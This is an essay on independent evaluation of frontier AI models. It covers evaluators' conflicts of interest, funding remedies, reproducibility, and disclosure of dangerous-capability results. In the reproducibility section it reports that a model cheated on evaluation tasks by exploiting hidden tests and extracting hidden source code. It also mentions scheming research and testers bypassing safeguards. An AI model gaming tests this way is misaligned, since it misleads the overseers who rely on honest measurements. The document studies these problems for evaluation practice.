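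Selection can distort findings even when every evaluator is unpaid and honest. Suppose three evaluators test a model separately, and each is as likely to underestimate the danger as to overestimate it. If the company sees all three results and publishes only the lowest, the public gets an underestimate unless all three were too high. The chance of an underestimate is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%. Companies usually have to choose an evaluator before they see results, which weakens the effect, but they know each evaluator's methods and past reports. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of its embedded teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

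An evaluator that needs a developer to invite it back may soften a criticism or accept a redaction it would otherwise oppose. This applies to unpaid evaluators too, since they can't do their work without access to the developer's models.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can influence it more than the evaluation fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about share ownership, because evaluators often recruit from AI companies and these recruits may hold shares they can't sell yet. A report that delays a launch could cost them money.

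Finally, evaluators may have friends at the company they are assessing, or may hope to work there. The field is small, and people move both ways between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded what became METR, and Mikita Balesni went from Apollo Research to OpenAI. Hiring from developers also has benefits for evaluators, because a former employee knows where to look for problems.

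### What METR refuses and what it still needs

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, CNBC (2026) reported. According to METR's funding page, it has never accepted money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised roughly $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, so no developer could put it out of business by withholding a fee.

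METR accepts free tokens from developers and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. These tokens are valuable, as the theft of about $600,000 in donated credits showed. METR could presumably buy some tokens with its new funding, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

METR also competes with developers for staff, which makes independence expensive even for a nonprofit. Barnes wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR needs people who can follow increasingly complex safety arguments and who might otherwise work at the companies.

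METR has been unusually open about the compromises it makes to get access. For its Frontier Risk Report, it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 under agreements that let a company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its private information. If a company had withdrawn because of bad results, the report would have been more reassuring about the industry, and readers would not have known that those results were missing.

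The companies could not veto the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements. But they could remove their own non-public information, and METR would contest a removal only if it had a fairly strong reason. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out a criticism of a company that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

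Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normally good practice. It becomes a bias if a flattering claim of the same quality would have stayed in, and outsiders can't check whether it would have. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to trust it, but it acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

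### Evaluators who also do business with developers

Accenture has a much greater conflict of interest in its work for Anthropic. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, are to test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly. The two companies had already announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses, under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on the model. A damaging finding could hurt Accenture's own sales by reducing its clients' trust in Claude.

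Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no significant other business with the developer. Anthropic justified the payment by saying the work was important and urgent, and noted that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to CNBC, it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small evaluator might not survive that loss. But the people who manage the partnership may care a great deal about keeping it, and Accenture's findings would be more credible if a firm with no Claude business confirmed them.

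Evaluators can take developers' money under stricter terms, as SecureBio does. It asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and refuses funding for others, and each public report discloses which applies. SecureBio never accepts payment that depends on the results, and developers cannot redact a finding for being unfavourable. These rules address the crudest kinds of influence, but a developer can still decide not to hire SecureBio again.

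OpenAI's embedded assessors have other ties. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test methods for preventing scheming, so it may now be assessing models that its work helped to shape. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. If it did, that is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a customer that might one day buy it.

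The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They would also exclude anyone from an assessment who owns shares in the company or whose immediate family does. OpenAI accepts that such ties need rules. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

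### Who paid for FrontierMath

A developer can also gain influence over a test by paying for it. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. FrontierMath doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but a developer could gain influence in the same way over a test that does.

Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, compared with about 2% for earlier models. In January 2025, Epoch AI said its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to many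 of the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set, and had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by using the questions to choose between versions of a model or harness. Readers who saw the o3 score needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers, and the contributors deserved to know whom they were working for.

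A holdout set gives some protection, because a model that does much better on questions its developer has seen than on similar hidden ones probably has an unfair advantage. SecureBio keeps holdout sets for its evaluations and regularly checks for such gaps. Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger donations. Its *Support us* page records $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath in March 2025.

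### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September, The Information published a story claiming that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's inquiry, as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on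 the encrypted app Signal. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three had raised safety concerns within the company and deny sharing confidential information outside it.

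OpenAI denies that safety concerns or criticism led to the firings. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. The company also referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, but did not describe it, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

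Both sides therefore agree that unapproved communication with an outsider played some part in the case. Nobody has published evidence that any of the three leaked a secret, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI was enforcing a legitimate rule or using it as a pretext.

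Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI announced new work with METR in November. They also said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. This claim is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer of them.

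### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives works comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required industrial plants with high potential for pollution to get an environmental audit every year. Private auditors visited the plants, measured their air and water pollution, and reported the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which was often too low to cover careful measurement.

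The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system. Under this system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
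- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these checks.

The researchers also had independent measurements taken at the other plants, which kept the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were making up acceptable numbers rather than measuring badly.

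Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest people taking the new jobs.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution readings) compared with plants under the old system. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it could see accurate reports.

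The Gujarat trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much any one change would achieve alone. This matters for AI because payment is the easiest of the three to change. Paying evaluators from a central fund while they still need the developer's invitation would reproduce only part of what the trial tested.

AI testing also lacks several conditions that helped the reform work. Gujarat had a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Most AI evaluators report to the public or to the developer, and no official has to act on what they find. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second team can tell whether the first was wrong. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to cross a threshold, there was no standard measurement that could settle the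 question.

Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a fund administrator could not sensibly send METR to do SecureBio's biology tests. With so few organisations, an evaluator would also expect to evaluate the same developer again soon.

The largest difference may be that Gujarat's auditors were reporting false numbers on a huge scale, while no comparable evidence exists against AI evaluators. A similar reform in AI would probably produce a smaller improvement because there is less outright dishonesty to remove. Random checks could still help. A second team could rerun part of an evaluator's work from its logs and look for weak elicitation, missing tests or unexplained changes to the scoring, even when it couldn't determine the overall risk.

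### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled levy | The evaluator no longer needs a fee from the company it assesses | The developer may still control access; the industry may lobby over the size of the levy |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't choose a lenient evaluator | There may be only one suitable evaluator; new teams have to learn how the company works |
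| Philanthropy | Evaluators can refuse developers' money | Donors have their own views and may stop giving |
| Public money | Evaluators depend less on companies and private donors | Politicians can cut the budget or influence priorities |
| Disclosure rules | Readers can take a known tie into account | The tie remains, and readers can't see claims that the evaluator left out |
| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators and employees have less to fear from speaking openly | A company can quietly stop inviting an evaluator |

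Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory levy, run by an administrator that neither developers nor evaluators would help govern. The administrator would collect the money and select, assign and pay the evaluators. A public body would approve its budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the board that oversees American financial auditors. There is precedent for making an industry pay for its own scrutiny, since drug companies already pay fees that fund the US regulator's review of their products.

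Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund that could start sooner. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a leading company in 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million, so contributions from a few companies could exceed what METR raised in its record six months. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money and that an independent nonprofit run the fund.

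Companies can stop paying into a voluntary fund. Meta tried to limit this problem with its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the board still depends on Meta for later contributions. An AI fund that received several years of money in advance would be safer than one that relied on yearly contributions, and a legal duty to pay would be safer still.

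Even without a fund, a firm can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo an outside review and can appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. METR's situation is nearly the reverse, since it takes no fee but needs the developer's consent. The British arrangement may give the reviewer more freedom, because a firm that dislikes the reviewer can't refuse the review.

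Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors who work with a single company after a set period, so that they don't become dependent on it. But rotation would lose some expertise. METR's knowledge of Anthropic, for example, has grown over several reviews, and a new team would need time to catch up. Keeping the old team on while the new one starts would reduce this loss.

Philanthropy has given METR more freedom than any other source of money currently could, but many donors fund this work because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They may prefer evaluators who share that belief, and an evaluator may expect alarming findings to attract more support. This would push findings in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because METR repeatedly agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low and more than halved its estimate of what GPT-5.4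 could do.

Donors can have financial ties to developers too. METR's supporters include donors who act on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main backer of Coefficient Giving, took part in the same round. Neither investment shows that a donor influenced a finding, and METR's refusal of money from AI companies still matters. But a policy that covers companies and their employees leaves out their investors, so evaluators should also disclose large donors' stakes in developers. Having many donors also helps if they don't all think alike.

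Public money would make evaluators less dependent on a small group of philanthropists. METR already receives some from the UK's AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office. But a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may not welcome a finding that slows them down. Taking money from several sources can limit each funder's influence if funders stay out of the research. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, and has separate committees to review its projects.

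Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and evaluators could improve it immediately. At the start of its next assessment, METR could name every company taking part, so that no company could withdraw unnoticed. METR would need no new powers to do this. Apollo has already secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI. Such statements are most useful when the evaluator can also describe disagreements that the company would rather keep private.

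Protection from retaliation has to cover employees as well as evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. The rules could name approved channels, give staff a way to reach evaluators without their managers' knowledge, and require the company to give written reasons if it punishes someone over such contact. An outside reviewer with access to the confidential evidence could then examine those reasons. In the OpenAI case, such a review might have established whether the three researchers had leaked anything, while keeping the company's secrets confidential.

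A rule against retaliation can't easily stop a developer from choosing a friendlier evaluator next time, because the developer can always give another reason for the change. Only a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's consent would solve this problem. Until evaluators have that right, developers could sign agreements that cover several model releases and that they can't end early because of an unfavourable report.

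## Whether others can reproduce the results

Even an independent evaluator can make mistakes, so its results are more credible if others can reproduce them. "Reproduce" can mean three things here, some harder than others.

To rerun a test, a second team uses the same tasks, model and settings and checks whether it gets a similar score. This catches flukes and mistakes in how the first team ran the test. SecureBio and OpenAI more or less did this when they got similar scores for Astra on the virology questions.

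A second team can repeat the test with new questions written to measure the same ability. A similar score suggests that the first result didn't depend on quirks in the original questions.

A second team reproduces a judgment of risk if it weighs the evidence for itself and reaches the same conclusion about whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI similarly distinguishes an evaluation, which is a single test, from an assessment, a broader judgment that may also draw on documents and interviews.

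| What the second team needs | To rerun the same test | To repeat it with new tasks | To reach its own judgment of risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The exact version, from the same provider, with the same settings | The same | The same, plus any versions the company uses internally |
| Tasks | The originals | New ones of the same kind and difficulty | Any that bear on the threat |
| Harness and prompts | Identical | Identical, or equally well suited to the model | As good as a capable attacker would use |
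| Attempts and token budget | Identical | Identical | What an attacker could afford |
| Scoring rules | The original code, including its treatment of refusals and cheating | The same rules, adapted to the new tasks | A threshold, and a reason for it |
| Logs | Full records, to find the cause of any difference | Full records from both tests | Full records, plus evidence about safeguards and use |

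*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a network of government AI institutes partly agreed on reproducibility. The network's members think evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, with enough detail for others to replicate the results and the analysis, a standard that mostly covers rerunning evaluations.

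Even an exact rerun is difficult, partly because a model's name doesn't fully identify what someone tested. Providers may serve the same model with different context lengths, or in a compressed form that performs worse. Even when testers set the model's randomness to zero, its answers vary between runs, partly because of how providers batch requests. A second team should therefore expect a similar score rather than identical transcripts.

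At least one result has been similar across different tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI then applied a similar calculation to METR's software tasks and got 4.2 months. This makes the rapid pace more believable, though AISI's estimate had been 8 months as recently as November 2025.

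### How far a choice can move a score

METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

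| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the calculation. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. A second team could copy its tasks, prompts and harness exactly and still report a figure more than 20 times as high by scoring the same behaviour differently. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a team that changed the wording might detect a different amount of cheating.

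I don't see a scoring rule that would suit every purpose here.

A model that reads the hidden answers hasn't shown that it can do 70 hours of programming, but its skill at exploiting the test software might be relevant to an assessment of its hacking ability.

The choice of harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but they allow an unusually clear comparison of two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

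| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Standard harness suits comparisons between companies' models, but the Provider Adapter is closer to what a dangerous-capability evaluation needs.

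ARC Prize now reports both scores with clear labels, but news coverage can omit the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

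OpenAI had investigated Sol's low score in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, much as Anthropic's set-up had done in the companies' 2025 exchange. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

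OpenAI could diagnose this because ARC Prize publishes its testing software and some of the games. OpenAI also had a stronger motive to investigate than it would have had after a low score on a hacking test.

### Ten runs of a simulated attack

Chance can also produce a difference that a second team won't reproduce. AISI's exercise "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. With only 10 runs of each version, chance could explain the apparent doubling.

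A confidence interval shows how little ten runs can establish. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10 runs, this gives about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. A true success rate of 45% would be compatible with both results.

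Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so comparing the two results directly is better. If both versions had the same success rate and together completed 9 of their 20 runs, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. These runs therefore don't establish an improvement.

AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. It allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so each version could require 4 billion tokens. Few university groups could afford this.

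The later version was probably better, given AISI's other evidence. It completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. Testers can also learn more from each run by counting the steps completed. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

For some decisions, the exact success rate matters less than whether the model can succeed at all, and the first three completions had already shown that it could. But a second team that could make only three attempts might well have seen no completions.

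### Public and private tasks

Publishing test tasks lets anyone check them, but the tasks may then end up in models' training data. Keeping them private delays this, but outsiders have to trust that the questions and scoring are sound.

SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems, had faulty questions and leaked answers. Each problem comes from a real repair to open-source software. The model reads a description of the fault and writes a fix, which has to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a function, so they rejected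 fixes that worked.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required. The faulty tests lowered scores while the leaked answers raised them, so a score alone couldn't show how well a model programmed.

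OpenAI recommended a newer set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review followed by a researcher's check found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and that a team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Private tasks can be just as faulty. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI funded, unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected and 12 removed, out of the original 350.

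These audits are strong evidence that checking finds errors, but weaker evidence that the checkers have to be outsiders. OpenAI had curated SWE-bench Verified itself in 2024, with three experts reviewing each candidate problem, and Epoch AI found the errors in its own test. Only the audit of SWE-bench Pro came from an organisation that hadn't made the test, and that organisation was a developer whose models were tested on it.

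Publishing the tasks lets more people check them. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks without asking anyone, whereas nobody could have audited FrontierMath without being given its problems. But publication doesn't guarantee a prompt check. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified appeared 18 months after the set did. A similar delay in checking a test of hacking or virology could be dangerous, because tasks that reject correct answers make a model look safer than it is.

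### Middle courses

A test's owner can publish some tasks and hold back the rest. ARC Prize publishes 25 demonstration games and takes its headline scores from other games. A gap between scores on the public and hidden tasks can reveal a leak, as with SecureBio's holdout sets, but only if both sets are equally hard. The owner should therefore split the tasks at random. The hidden set also has to be large, because with 50 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and a small leak would go unnoticed.

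Another option is to keep all tasks private but let trusted reviewers inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. This also allows outside checks of tasks too hazardous to publish. Each task would need several reviewers, since OpenAI's engineers and AI agents disagreed about how many tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

A second evaluator could replicate the test by rerunning some of the original tasks to check the first team's work, then trying new tasks of its own. If the scores matched on the original tasks but not on the new ones, the problem would probably lie in the tasks rather than in how either team ran them.

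Some tests avoid leaked answers by using questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. A question can't be reused once its solution is public, so such a test keeps needing new ones.

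Hacking tests could work similarly, because software can often confirm that an attack succeeded and testers can use flaws with no published exploit. Biology is harder to test this way because no program can confirm that a model's laboratory advice would work.

### Agreeing on the risk

Two evaluators can agree on a model's scores and still disagree about how dangerous it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI gathered the public evidence to examine Anthropic's claims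 independently.

Repeating the same exercise wouldn't settle this dispute, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. Two evaluators could make different assumptions about that and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

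A second evaluator may also lack some of the evidence. For example, to retrace METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator would need the scores from other tests that OpenAI shared with METR.

### The institutes' guidance

Government institutes have begun to agree on what evaluators should record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* appeared in July 2026. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. Its main recommendations are that evaluators should:

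- define what they want to measure, and why, before they start
- record the model version, provider, exact version of the test code, prompts, settings and scoring method
- keep full logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's decisions
- run several trials of each question and report the uncertainty
- compare a sample of an AI grader's decisions with human judgments
- read transcripts and look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised a test

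The network also wants evaluators to use different questions for improving their prompts and for producing the final score. It calls using the same questions for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 25 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with every prompt. By luck alone, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 65% on average. A second team that used this prompt on new questions should expect 50%.

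As a starting point, the network suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, then using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the questions reserved for the final score while they tune. They should also record the settings they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

Developers can follow some of this advice more easily than outsiders can. They know exactly which version of a model they are testing, can turn off its safeguards and have the resources to run many trials. An outsider who tests a closed model through its public interface may not know how the provider is serving it. The network advises outsiders to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, but this helps only if the developer's scores are sound.

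Open evaluation still meets the guidance better overall, because others can see its records. A developer could follow every recommendation, but outsiders could not confirm this if it kept its logs and rejected settings private. The advantage of open evaluation is greatest for open-weight models, since a second team can download the same version. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the companies' involvement. Open evaluation of closed models also leaves better records, but the test itself is often weaker.

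The guidance also leaves out some of the hardest cases, including how to interpret results and how to run tests of agents that use tools over many steps, though the network says many of its recommendations apply to those tests too. Sol's time horizon, Astra's puzzle games and AISI's simulated attacks all involve such agents. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents in its next round of guidance. It could start by asking evaluators to report scores under each reasonable treatment of cheating, as METR did, and with more than one harness, as ARC Prize now does.

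## What should be published about dangerous capabilities

Full logs let a second team check a test, but the log of a successful attack also shows how to carry it out. Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately whether to publish each part of a result, because some parts would help an attacker far more than others.

### The parts of a result

Suppose testers conclude that a model can help novices with dangerous laboratory work. That conclusion is the headline finding, and the score is the number that supports it. The method is how they ran the test, including the model version, the safeguards and the scoring rules. The tasks are the questions they gave the model, and the transcripts are its answers. The elicitation technique is the prompts, tools or training that brought out the ability.

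| Part | Whom publication helps | What harm it could do | Who could check the claim if this part stayed private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline finding | Customers, governments, other developers, people who defend against attacks | Draws attackers' attention to the model | Nobody outside, because they wouldn't know of the claim |
| Score | Anyone who compares models or tracks progress | Very little, though a ranking shows attackers which model is strongest | Teams with the same test and access to the model |
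| Method | Other testers and critics | Little in outline, more if the details give away the tasks | The developer and reviewers it admits |
| Tasks | Teams that want to rerun the test | May contain dangerous information, or leak into training data | Reviewers bound by a confidentiality agreement |
| Transcripts | People looking for cheating, refusals and scoring mistakes | May contain the model's working answers | Vetted experts in the subject |
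| Elicitation technique | Developers repairing safeguards, and testers who would otherwise underestimate models | May work as instructions for misusing several companies' models | Developers and government institutes |

Evaluators should nearly always publish their main finding. Publishing it might attract attackers, but they can try the leading models themselves, and developers already advertise how capable their models are. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that published results also give governments and others time to prepare for a dangerous ability. They think publication is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer often can't reverse their release.

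A score alone gives an attacker almost nothing, so evaluators can publish it with its margin of error. They can also describe hazardous tasks without publishing them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests explaining how the team created and validated the questions, and perhaps adding invented examples. Readers can then judge whether the questions fit the threat, but they can't check the scoring key for wrong answers.

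A description is a poor substitute for transcripts, since OpenAI found the giveaway variable name in its protein-binding test only by reading the transcripts. A vetted expert could instead read a random sample of them and publish the number of scoring errors, which would show readers how far to trust the score without revealing the model's answers.

Decisions about publishing elicitation techniques should distinguish ordinary engineering from ways to defeat safeguards. OpenAI did not reduce safety by explaining that its models do better on puzzle games when a harness preserves their reasoning. But if a prompt reliably makes a model give weapons advice, only people who can address the problem need the exact wording. The public can still learn that testers got past the safeguards, roughly how long it took and how much skill they needed.

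### Reasons for secrecy

A company may withhold information because publishing it would help an attacker, spoil a test, help a competitor or embarrass the company. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies.

A useful test of a company's reasons for withholding a detail is whether it would have withheld the same detail if the result had been reassuring. Hazardous questions are just as hazardous when a model fails them, so a company that publishes its questions when the model fails them and withholds them when it succeeds probably has a motive other than safety. The test doesn't work for transcripts, because publishing a failed attempt is usually harmless and publishing a successful one may not be.

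SecureBio makes its safety redactions less arbitrary by comparing material with a reference set called BioTIER, by consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or by doing both. A developer could do the same, so that its own staff wouldn't be the only judges of what is too dangerous to publish.

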